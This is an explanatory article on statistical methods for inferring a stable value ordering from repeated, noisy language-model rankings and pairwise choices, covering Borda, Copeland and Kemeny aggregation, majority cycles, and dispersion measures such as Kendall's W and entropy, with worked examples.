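# Inferring a Stable Value Ordering from Repeated, Noisy Language Model Rankings

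## What does it mean to say that a model has a value ordering?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of writing to continue text, then tuned to answer questions. Many people now ask these models about situations where values conflict, such as whether to tell a friend a painful truth, and researchers would like to know which values a model's answers favour. The simplest method is to give the model a list of values, such as honesty, care, fairness and liberty, and ask it to rank them from most to least important. However, the model often gives a different order when the same request is repeated word for word.

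The Marquis de Condorcet wrote in 1785 about the contradictions that can arise from combining voters' rankings, and in 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of how people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Later statisticians developed ways to estimate one ordering from many conflicting answers, and researchers now apply these methods to language models. The result is an ordering such as "honesty, care, fairness, liberty". How much we can conclude about the model from such an ordering depends on how the answers arose and what kind of answers they were.

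### How one prompt yields several orders

A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or numbers. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute variation in the output to the draw, because the probabilities for an identical prompt stay the same while the drawn token can differ. The temperature setting controls how closely the draw follows the probabilities.

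Some made-up numbers show what this does to a ranking. Suppose that each value's name is a single token and that the model gives "honesty" a probability of 0.6 of coming first. With "honesty" on the page, "care" has a probability of 0.75 of coming next, and after those two "fairness" has 0.8. Liberty then takes the last place by default. The probability of the whole order is the product:

0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36

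The most likely ordering is honesty, care, fairness, liberty, which appears in about seven answers out of twenty. The rest give other orderings. An early draw also affects the later ones. If "care" happens to come out first, the model computes the remaining places from a text that already begins with "care".

### Full rankings, pairwise choices and token probabilities

Researchers collect three kinds of data from this process. The first is a full ranking, in which the model puts a fixed list of items in order in one answer. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rank 140 moral statements, ten times at each of two temperatures. They measured agreement between repeats with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two Qwen3 models returned the same order every time, with a correlation of 1.00, while GPT-5.1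 averaged about 0.48.

A full ranking of n items gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons at once, which is six for four values and 9,730 for 140 statements. It also keeps together the judgements made in the same answer, so a researcher can check whether the answers that put care first also tend to put liberty last. But a single ranking cannot show a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so any inconsistency appears only between answers.

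Pairwise choices can show such a circle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented two states of the world as options A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. This is a forced choice, meaning that the question allows no tie, neutral answer or refusal. Repeating the question gives a win rate, the share of answers that choose one item over the other. Because an option's position can affect the choice, researchers usually ask the question in both orders. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes running ten trials in each order for every pair and pooling the results into one figure.

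A win rate shows how lopsided each comparison is, and a set of win rates may not fit any order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives an example from dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Measuring win rates takes many questions. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and Chawla and colleagues put every pair to each model in four wordings and both orders, with repeats. Each choice is also a separate answer, so the data don't show which judgements would have gone together in one ranking.

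Rankings built from pairwise choices can agree with each other more than direct rankings do. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025), which ranks the features of a data set by how interesting they are, compares twenty rankings of each kind. On a set of five features, the average Kendall tau, another measure of agreement that reaches 1 for identical orders, was 0.615 for direct rankings and 0.854 for pairwise ones. Averaging may explain part of that gap. Five items make ten pairs, so a ranking built from pairs combines at least ten answers, and one odd answer affects it less.

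A model's choice probabilities can be read from its first answer token, without asking the question repeatedly. Wasson and colleagues showed models two moral violations labelled 1 and 2, asked which was worse, and told them to reply with only a number. They then read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and divided each by the sum of the two. Probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24, for example, would become 0.75 and 0.25. This method gives the choice probabilities directly, while sampling twenty answers would only estimate them.

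The method assumes that the first token stands for the answer. In tests by Wasson and colleagues, the two labels together had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so the assumption is reasonable there. It is more doubtful for earlier chat models. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities did not match the answers that models wrote out, and *Look at the Text* (2024) shows a case of the same mismatch in Llama2-7b-Chat.

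Models that reason before they answer close this route. Such a model first writes a stretch of working, itself sampled token by token, and the working affects the choice. The probability of an answer y to a question x is then a sum over every possible working z, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

Suppose that 70% of workings focus on deception and lead to honesty with probability 0.95, while 30% focus on hurt feelings and lead to honesty with probability 0.10. The overall probability of honesty is 0.665 + 0.03, or about 0.70. A researcher who read the answer token's probability after a single working would get 0.95 or 0.10, not 0.70. Reading it before any working would instead measure how the model answers without reasoning. Nobody can list all the workings, so the overall probability has to be estimated by repeated sampling,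 as *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does.

Commercial services also restrict access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, requesting them from that model produces an error unless reasoning is switched off. OpenAI's *Models* lists no "off" setting for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, although the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still have one. To get token probabilities, Wasson and colleagues ran all five of their models without reasoning, and they left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide them. For the most capable models, researchers therefore have to rely on repeated rankings and repeated choices.

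### Twenty invented rankings

In this invented example, a researcher sends a model the same prompt twenty times, asking it to rank honesty (H), care (C), fairness (F) and liberty (L), and gets back the following orders, best first.

| Ranking | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| HCFL | 7 |
| CHFL | 4 |
| HFCL | 3 |
| HCLF | 3 |
| CHLF | 1 |
| FHCL | 1 |
| LFCH | 1 |
| Total | 20 |

Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and seven of those orders appear among the twenty rankings in this example. HCFL is the most common, but it accounts for little more than a third of the rankings. The rankings are still far from random, since honesty comes first in 13 and liberty comes last in 15. Honesty ranks above care in 14, a win rate of 0.70. Ten rankings are CHFL, HFCL or HCLF, each of which differs from HCFL by a swap of two adjacent items, and one is LFCH, the reverse of HCFL.

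### A description of behaviour

Most readers of this table will see one order, HCFL, with departures from it. Such an order is a latent ordering, a single order that someone posits behind many differing answers. It describes the answers as if they came from that order with some noise added. Chawla and colleagues use the language of preference in the same way, and note that they imply no mechanism inside the model. The network need not contain a stored list with honesty at the top. The description is good if the order, together with a rule for how answers depart from it, reproduces the frequencies in the table and predicts answers the researcher has not yet collected.

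An order can describe a set of choices only if the choices are complete and transitive. Choices are complete if every pair has a verdict, and transitive if x ranks above z whenever x ranks above y and y ranks above z. When both conditions hold for a finite list, we can give each item x a score u(x) such that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ranks above y. Only the order of the scores matters, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe HCFL as well as 100, 3, 2 and 1 do.

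Saying that a model "has" a value ordering may mean that it gives the same answers when asked again, that a single ordering describes its answers, or that the ordering guides what it does, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Repetition is the easiest property to check, but it is the weakest evidence of a value ordering. A model that copied the list in the order of the prompt would give the same ranking every time it saw that prompt. A model that always chose honesty over care, care over fairness, and fairness over honesty would also repeat itself perfectly, even though no ordering fits those choices. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat agreement between repeats as a measure of reliability, separate from whether the rankings resemble the human ones they collected. Conversely, answers that vary can still reflect an underlying order, as the twenty rankings may.

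Whether one order describes the answers depends partly on how strict the test is. Wasson and colleagues examined 60 sets of choices, each with 21 pairs of moral violations. In 36 sets, a single order agreed with the more probable choice in every pair. When they required a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair, only 8 sets passed. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted one scale of utilities to each of seven models in each of four domains, such as countries and policies. The scales predicted on average 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. This test is less strict because a scale can reach 94% accuracy even when some choices contradict it, whereas a single cycle is enough to fail a set in the test by Wasson and colleagues.

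Pooling makes a single order easier to find, but that order is sometimes misleading. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all conditions, four of the five models each fitted a single order. For three of those four, the pooled order matched none of the orders from the separate conditions.

Mazeika and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that coherent preferences amount to value systems that guide a model's actions. Testing this requires evidence from outside the ranking task. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece of writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake then compared the pieces. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance, although the same models' choices between outcomes were highly predictable. An order may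 also come from a process that has nothing to do with values. For example, a model that ranked the four words by how often each occurred in its training text would return the same list every time.

### Three sources of variation

Even the modest claim that HCFL describes the twenty answers has competing alternatives. The answers may differ because of sampling noise, since the model draws tokens at random and can respond differently to an identical prompt. If so, all twenty answers share one latent ordering, swaps between neighbours are common errors, and LFCH is the result of a rare series of unlikely draws. More answers would give a more precise estimate of how often each ordering occurs, but each new answer would be just as unpredictable.

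An elicitation artefact is a regular pattern in the answers that comes from the wording, the order of the options, the labels or the response format. Repeating the same prompt does not remove it, because every answer contains it. If the imaginary researcher's prompt named the values as "honesty, care, fairness and liberty", HCFL might be common partly because of that list, and twenty answers to the one prompt could not reveal this. An artefact can therefore look like stability until someone changes the question. When *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compare fifteen countries, a new wording significantly shifted 8.9% of the results.

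*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the deployment context, the setting in which the model is to work, shifted 35.6% of them. Repeating an identical question helps separate such effects from noise. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) describes giving each model the same scenarios again after three to four weeks. If the choices change, the model is unstable even on identical prompts. If they stay the same on the repeat but change when the scenario is reframed, the framing is responsible.

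The answers may also come from a mixture of several orderings, each with its own weight. The five of twenty rankings that put care first could be noisy reports of HCFL or accurate reports of a second ordering. The single LFCH ranking could come from a rare third ordering. Chawla and colleagues argue that mixtures often explain the cycles in models' choices better than noise around a single ordering does.

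The win rate for one pair of values is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Honesty beats care in 14 of the 20 answers. A single order with honesty on top would produce that split if noise reversed the pair 30% of the time. So would two fixed orders, if the model used one that ranks honesty above care 70% of the time and one that ranks care above honesty 30% of the time. To tell the explanations apart, we need to look at where the other values fall in the same rankings, or at answers to a different prompt.

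## How are many rankings combined into one?

Researchers usually begin by combining the repeated answers into a consensus ranking, a single ranking that represents the whole set. They can compute one from any set of rankings, even random shuffles, so a consensus ranking does not show that a latent ordering exists. It is a candidate ordering that they can then test against the answers.

The common methods come from the study of elections and treat each answer as one vote. Three of them, named after Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, need only a table of how often each value ranks above each of the others. In the table for the twenty-ranking example, each cell shows the number of answers that rank the row's value above the column's.

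| | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | – | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| Care | 6 | – | 15 | 19 |
| Fairness | 2 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Liberty | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Jean-Charles de Borda's method, published in 1781, sorts the items by their mean rank. Honesty came first in 13 answers, second in six and last in one, so its mean rank is (13 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 20 = 1.45. The mean rank can also be calculated from the table, because an item's rank is one more than the number of items above it. Other values ranked above honesty 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 times, which gives 1 + 9/20 = 1.45. Care has a mean rank of 2.00, fairness 2.90 and liberty 3.65, so the Borda order is HCFL.

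Copeland's method, from 1951, ranks values by how many others each one beats in more than half of the answers. Honesty beats three, care two, fairness one and liberty none, so the order is again HCFL. The size of a majority does not matter, so honesty's 14–6 win over care counts as much as its 19–1 win over liberty.

Kemeny's method looks for the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the answers. For HCFL, we add up the answers that contradict each of its six pairs:

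6 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 5 = 20

HCFL has 20 disagreements, the fewest possible, because it matches the majority on every pair. The one LFCH answer contributes six of those 20 disagreements. The next best order is CHFL, with 28, and the reverse order, LFCH, has 100. The Kemeny ranking is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the central order in the Mallows model, a probability model described below.

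*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the three methods return the same order. Whenever x beats y and y beats z, x's win rate over z must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. In the example, honesty has a win rate of 0.70 over care, and care has 0.75 over fairness. Honesty's win rate over fairness must therefore be at least 0.75, and it is 0.90. The other three sets of three values also meet the condition.

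The methods can agree on real data even when two items are nearly tied. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' replies to each of 3,000 questions five times, shuffling the replies each time. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all put the models in the same order, although the third-placed model beat the fourth in only 52% of comparisons. But that result came from 15,000 rankings, and with only twenty, such a slight preference could easily come out reversed.

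### Majority cycles

Majority preferences between pairs of items do not always produce an order, because they can form a majority cycle. If equal numbers of answers rank three items ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B in two thirds of them, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds.

Borda gives all three items a mean rank of 2, and Copeland gives each of them one win, so both methods produce a three-way tie. Kemeny rules out three of the six possible orders but leaves the other three tied. With one answer of each kind, ABC, BCA and CAB each have four disagreements, while the remaining orders each have five.

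When some orderings appear more often than others, the methods can give three different results. For example, if eight answers are ABC, seven are BCA and five are CAB, then A beats B 13–7, B beats C 15–5 and C beats A 12–8, so there is still a cycle.

- Copeland again reports a three-way tie.
- Kemeny returns ABC, with 24 disagreements, because this order overrides only the narrowest majority, C over A.
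- Borda returns BAC, with mean ranks of 1.90 for B, 1.95 for A and 2.15 for C.

Someone who ran only one of these methods would get a clean-looking answer or an unexplained tie, and might not notice the cycle. It is therefore worth checking the table for cycles before choosing a method. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend an old statistic for this, the coefficient of consistency. It starts from the number of circular triads, which are sets of three items that beat each other in a circle. If item i beats s_i others, the number of circular triads among n items is:

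T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The coefficient is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of circular triads that n items can have. The coefficient ranges from 0, when there are as many circular triads as possible, to 1, when there are none. In the twenty-ranking example, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so T = 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 and the coefficient is 1. In the ABC, BCA, CAB example, the coefficient is 0.

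Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models choose which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, then applied the coefficient to those choices. As the number of cases grew, the share of circular triads stayed about the same. In their simulation with evenly spaced items, the share fell quickly because most triads in a long list contain items that are far apart and easy to order. A longer list therefore may not reduce the share of circular triads in a real model's choices. The models chose only once per pair in each run, so some of these cycles may be sampling noise that repeated choices would average out.

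The same experiments show that a consensus can be stable even when the judgments behind it contain many cycles. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the final rankings that varied least from run to run on all four data sets, yet it had the lowest coefficient of consistency on three of them.

### Disagreement without a cycle

Borda and Kemeny can also differ when the pairwise majorities form a consistent order. Suppose a model ranks only honesty, care and fairness, and gives the order HCF twelve times and CFH eight times. Honesty beats both other values 12–8, and care beats fairness 20–0. Kemeny returns HCF, which has 16 pairwise disagreements with the model's rankings, compared with 20 for CHF. Borda returns CHF because the mean ranks are 1.6 for care, 1.8 for honesty and 2.6 for fairness.

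The difference comes from fairness. In the eight CFH answers, fairness ranks between care and honesty, so honesty is two places below care, and Borda counts both places. In the twelve HCF answers, honesty is only one place above care. If we delete fairness from every answer, the mean ranks become 1.4 for honesty and 1.6 for care, and Borda puts honesty first.

In studies of values, the researcher chooses the list, and under Borda, adding a value that nobody is interested in can change which of two others ranks higher. Kemeny and Copeland avoid the problem in this case, and both always put an item first if it beats every other item by majority. But when majority preferences form a cycle, removing one item can break the cycle and reorder the rest under either method. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Le Caillec and colleagues cite, shows that no method can meet every desirable criterion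 at once.

I don't think Borda's use of distance is simply a mistake, because ranking honesty last may be stronger evidence against it than ranking it just below care. But that depends on whether the places in between mean anything, and a list of values has no natural spacing.

### The cost of finding the Kemeny ranking

Borda and Copeland need only sums over the table. Kemeny requires a search over the possible orders, of which there are 5,040 for seven values, about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty.

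*Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) notes that the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items, and finding one would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case as lists get longer, so it matters little for seven values, where a computer can score all 5,040 orders.

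For somewhat longer lists, dynamic programming avoids most of the work. The idea is to find the best order for every small set of items and build up from there. When we put an item last in a set, the disagreements this adds depend on which items come before it, but not on their order. So the lowest cost for a set S is:

cost(S) = the minimum, over each item x in S, of cost(S without x) + the number of times x ranks above another member of S

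In the twenty-ranking example, the best order of honesty and care alone is HC, with 6 disagreements. Putting fairness after them adds 2 + 5, for a total of 13. The best order ending with care has 23, and the best ending with honesty has 37, so the program keeps HCF. Putting liberty last adds 1 + 1 + 5, which brings the total to the 20 found earlier. Twenty items have about a million subsets, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

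This stops working long before a list reaches 140 items, the number of moral statements that Zheng and colleagues used. For longer lists, Meilă and colleagues build the order from the top down. Their program keeps a set of partial orders, calculates the least disagreement with the rankings that each could have when finished, and always extends the one with the lowest value. It creates only n(n + 1)/2 − 1 partial orders in the best case, or 9,869 for 140 items, but in the worst case it still has to examine every order. The search is fast when the answers cluster tightly around one order. It is slow when they scatter widely or come from several orderings, which are often the cases where a single consensus is least meaningful.

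Approximate methods are also available. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) sorts up to 50 items by their total win rates, then repeatedly makes the swap that removes the most disagreement. It stops when no swap helps, so the final order may not be the best one.

### Shuffling the list before combining

If the answers share a bias caused by how the question is asked, such as favouring the first item in the list, the consensus ranking will have it too. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2023) proposed a remedy called permutation self-consistency. The model ranks the list several times, with the items reshuffled each time, and the results are combined into a Kemeny ranking.

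They also proved that the method finds the true order if it has enough answers. The proof assumes that each answer gets a random subset of the items in the right relative order and arranges the others at random. Every pair then comes out right with a probability of at least 0.5 + δ, for some positive δ. With m answers, the chance that most of them have a given pair wrong is at most exp(−2mδ²). Multiplying by the number of pairs limits the chance of any wrong majority:

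n(n − 1)/2 × exp(−2mδ²)

This limit on the error shrinks towards zero as the number of answers m grows, and if all the majorities are right, so is the Kemeny ranking. For seven values and a win rate of at least 0.7 in every pair, it takes about 75 answers to lower the limit to 5%. For a win rate of 0.6, it takes about 300. The true error is usually smaller than this limit, but we can conclude little from the proof alone when there are only twenty answers.

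The requirement that each pair come out right more often than wrong, averaged over all list orders, matters more than the speed. Shuffling can meet this requirement when errors depend on an item's position in the list, because it spreads them over all the items, but it doesn't correct errors caused by the item itself. If a model ranks a value too low because its label is awkward, it will probably do so wherever the value appears in the list, and collecting more answers will only make the wrong order look more certain.

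Tang and colleagues tested the method on tasks with known answers, using twenty shuffles. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by size, its score rose from 83.5 for a typical single answer to 89.6, where 100 is a perfect order. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.0 to 75.2, and the smaller Mistral-7B from 34.7 to 52.9. When the models ranked search results by relevance, the method helped in 13 of 16 comparisons. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the gain from twenty. Replacing Kemeny with Borda lowered scores by only about 0.4 points on average, so most of the improvement came from combining shuffled answers, not from the choice between the two methods.

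Later tests support a more limited claim:

- **Agreement:** Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled rankings with Borda. The average Kendall tau between rankings of the same 25 items rose from between 0.58 and 0.70 to between 0.72 and 0.80, depending on the model and data. The accuracy of the recommendations barely changed, and some effect of list position remained.
- **Number of shuffles:** Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found that results peaked after six or eight shuffles for an ordinary ranking model. A model trained to ignore position peaked after four or six and gained less.
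- **Worst cases:** Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that pick one option from a list. On average, 10.4% of questions separated the model's mean accuracy from its accuracy when it had to be right under every order tested. Averaging over two, four and eight random orders cut this gap to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate each position's general advantage and divide it out, but this made the gap slightly larger. They suggest that the effect of order depends mostly on the question. If the same holds for values, a correction measured on one list may not work on another, and researchers will have to shuffle each list they use. With four values, they can use all 24 list orders equally often, so that each value appears equally often in each position.

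Training the model to ignore position worked better than shuffling in most of the runs by Qiao and colleagues. But such training is little help for measuring a model's values, since it could change the model's answers.

There is also no known correct ordering of values to check against, so shuffling can show which order a model gives on average when list position is balanced, but not whether that order is right. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) gives a warning from recommendation systems. It used Borda to combine four shuffled rankings and checked whether popular and obscure items got a share of the top places that matched their relevance. For both models tested, combining moved the result closer to this target on one data set and further away on the other.

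### How far a few odd answers can move the result

Deleting the reversed answer, LFCH, from the twenty-ranking example changes none of the three results. To see how many reversed answers would change a result, we can replace some of the seven HCFL answers with more copies of LFCH.

| HCFL answers replaced by LFCH | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HCFL | HCFL | HCFL |
| 4 | HCFL | H and C tie for first, then F, L | HCFL and CHFL tie |
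| 5 | HCFL | CHFL | CHFL and CHLF tie |
| 6 | CHFL | C and H tie for first, F and L tie for third | CHLF |

Borda keeps honesty above care through the most reversals here, because it gives honesty extra credit for the three HFCL answers, where honesty is two places above care. Copeland and Kemeny depend on honesty's 14–6 majority over care, which four reversals turn into a tie.

The comparison reverses if the odd answers are CFLH, with care first and honesty last. Three such replacements are enough to put care on top under Borda, with mean ranks of 1.85 for care and 1.90 for honesty. Copeland and Kemeny still return HCFL, because honesty beats care 11–9. Honesty and care tie at four replacements, and the result under both methods changes at five. An answer that moves one value from top to bottom changes that value's mean rank a lot, but it counts as only one vote in each pairwise majority.

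Le Caillec and colleagues define a breakdown function as the smallest share of rankings that someone would have to change to move the consensus by a given Kendall distance. In the twenty-ranking example, the smallest possible move requires changing 3 of the 20 rankings for Borda, if the changes are chosen to do the most damage. It requires changing 5 for Copeland and Kemeny, although 4 changes can produce a tie.

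In further simulations, 3,000 agents with rankings of seven items averaged their information across a network, while some agents held a fully reversed ranking. Early in the process, Copeland's result began to shift at a lower share of reversed rankings than Borda's, but later its errors were smaller. So neither method was more robust throughout, even against a single type of odd answer.

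## How much do repeated rankings disagree?

The consensus would be HCFL whether all twenty answers were HCFL or only a slim majority favoured its order on each pair. A consensus ranking therefore needs an accompanying measure of dispersion, meaning how much the answers differ. Researchers commonly use the mean Kendall distance, the mean Spearman correlation, Kendall's W and the entropy of the win rates. Each leaves something out, and the score that random answers would get depends on how many answers there are.

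### Distance to the consensus

The mean Kendall distance is the average number of pairs that an answer ranks differently from the consensus. The twenty answers have 20 disagreements with HCFL in total, so their mean distance is 1.0.

A random ranking is equally likely to put a pair in either order, so on average it contradicts a fixed order on half the pairs. That is 3 of the 6 pairs for four values, and n(n − 1)/4 pairs for n items. The answers contradict HCFL on far fewer pairs. The Mallows model uses the number of contradicted pairs as its distance and adds a parameter for dispersion.

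Very different sets of answers can have the same mean. Twenty answers with one swapped pair each would also average 1.0, and so would a set made up of sixteen copies of HCFL, three full reversals and one answer with two swapped pairs. The first set looks like small slips, while the second suggests that the model occasionally follows another order. The mean distance also gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom.

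### Spearman correlation and Kendall's W

We can also compare the answers with each other, without computing a consensus. Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Between HCFL and CHFL, honesty and care each move one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Twenty answers make 190 such comparisons, and their mean is 0.54.

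Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, leads to the same figure with less work. Add up the ranks that each value received, which gives 29 for honesty, 40 for care, 58 for fairness and 73 for liberty. If the answers had no common tendency, each sum would be close to the average of 50. S is the sum of the squared differences from that average:

S = 21² + 10² + 8² + 23² = 1,134

W divides S by the largest value it could have with m rankings of n items:

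W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = 13,608 / 24,000 = 0.567

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the rank sums are equal. For m rankings, the mean Spearman correlation is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or 10.34/19 = 0.54 here, so reporting both adds no information.

Because W depends only on the rank sums, it can't distinguish a model with no order from a model with two opposite ones. If ten answers were HCFL and ten were LFCH, every rank sum would be 50 and W would be 0, although the model used only two of the 24 possible orders. The mean distance from any order would be 3.0, the same as for random rankings.

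### Entropy of the win rates

Entropy measures how evenly a set of answers divides between the options. For a pair with win rate p, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if the model always puts the two values in the same order, and 1 if it ranks each one above the other half the time.

| Pair | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Care over fairness | 0.75 | 0.81 |
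| Fairness over liberty | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Honesty over liberty | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Care over liberty | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The average entropy is 0.59, but the separate rows are more useful because they show which comparisons vary across the repeated rankings. Entropy is highest for pairs of values that are next to each other in the consensus ranking, and the rankings are most evenly split on which value comes first.

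Choices with low entropy can still fail to form a consistent order. In a majority cycle of three items, where each beats the next in two thirds of the answers, every pair has an entropy of 0.92. Three items in a consistent order with the same win rates would have the same entropies. Mazeika and colleagues raise this problem for a related measure, the average confidence of a model's choices. They found that larger models chose more decisively, but noted that decisive choices might still be random arrangements, and they tested for cycles separately.

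Researchers sometimes calculate the entropy of a single value's ranks instead, but entropy ignores how far apart the ranks are. Honesty came first 13 times, second six times and last once. If it had come first 13 times, last six times and third once, the entropy would be the same. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure for ordered survey answers, called dissention, that accounts for distance from the mean. On its scale from 0 to 1, honesty's actual ranks score 0.38 and the altered ones 0.88.

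### A firm bottom and a contested top

Suppose ten answers were HCFL and ten were CHFL. The model would always put fairness third and liberty last, but the answers would be evenly split on which value came first. W would be 0.90 and the mean distance to HCFL only 0.5, which most readers would take as strong agreement.

Now suppose that ten answers were HCFL and ten were HCLF. The model always puts honesty first and care second, and only the last two places vary. W is again 0.90, the mean distance is again 0.5, and the average entropy is also the same, but only this second set shows which value the model puts first. The entropies of the separate pairs distinguish the two sets, because the pair with an entropy of 1 is honesty and care in the first set and fairness and liberty in the second.

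### What random rankings would score

Independent random rankings have an average Spearman correlation of 0, but the average W of m such rankings is 1/m, which is 0.5 for two rankings, 0.2 for five and 0.05 for twenty. W can also exceed its average by chance, and about one in twenty sets of five random rankings of four values has a W above 0.5. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which uses W to compare how six neural networks rank six types of attack, describes a W of 0 as agreement no better than chance, but six random rankings have an average W of 0.17.

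It is safer to build the chance distribution directly by shuffling the items at random in every ranking, computing W, and repeating this thousands of times. If the real W exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, independent random rankings are an unlikely explanation for the agreement. Small sets don't need sampling. With three rankings of six items, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* keeps the first ranking fixed and goes through all 518,400 combinations of the other two.

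Researchers usually choose the consensus to be as close as possible to the same answers they then compare with it, which biases the distance downward, especially when there are few answers. A single answer is always at distance 0 from its own consensus. The figure of 3.0 applies only to an order fixed in advance. For random rankings of four values, the mean distance to the best-fitting order averages 1.5 with two answers, about 1.9 with five and about 2.5 with twenty. The example's 1.0 is still well below 2.5, but a mean distance of 1.5 from two answers would not indicate agreement.

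One way to avoid the bias is to compute the consensus from half the answers and measure its distance to the other half. Another is to average the distances between pairs of answers, which requires no consensus. With the second method, random rankings average 3.0 however many there are, and the twenty answers average 1.62.

Entropy estimated from a small sample is also biased downward. For five tosses of a fair coin, the estimate averages 0.83 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. A pair that looks fairly settled after five answers may therefore not be settled at all.

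### Kendall's W in a study of cultural values

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) used W to check a test of cultural values in language models. Each of the test's 224 scenarios offers two acceptable courses of action. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative rather than obedient on one axis, or secular rather than sacred on the other. The study ranked twenty models by score, then checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the conditions changed. These rankings order models rather than values, but the statistics work the same way.

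Some models ranked items as tied, and tied items share the average of their ranks. Ties lower the maximum possible S, so the ordinary formula understates agreement. For example, it gives 0.9 for two identical rankings of 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The tie-corrected formula subtracts m × Σ(t³ − t) from the denominator, where t is the size of each tied group, and gives 1. The correction is unnecessary if the ranking prompt forbids ties.

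Didenko and colleagues compared each W with 20,000 sets of random rankings. The table gives results for the emancipative axis first and the secular axis second.

| Condition changed | Rankings compared | W | Average W by chance | 95th percentile by chance | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.59, 0.41 |
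| Language | 2 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90, 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97, 0.99 |

Every W is above its chance range, but the same value means different things in different rows. A W of 0.51 is about twice the chance average across four roles, but would be no better than chance across two languages.

Changing the model's role, which ranged from advising a person to judging someone else's behaviour, disturbed the rankings most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes, but models in the middle moved a long way. T-lite went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the secular one. W can therefore be moderate when models at the extremes keep similar ranks but those in the middle are barely ordered. The scores also changed with the role. Averaged over all models, the share of emancipative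 or secular choices was 0.57 when the model acted for someone and 0.80 when it judged someone else. W does not measure a shift that all models share.

Part of the disagreement came from the test itself, because each role and theme had its own scenarios. The rankings would have differed somewhat even if the models were perfectly stable. To estimate this effect, Didenko and colleagues randomly shuffled scenarios between roles and between themes. On the secular axis, the highest mean correlation they could expect was 0.44 across themes and 0.56 across roles. The observed 0.41 across themes is consistent with complete stability, but the 0.35 across roles is not.

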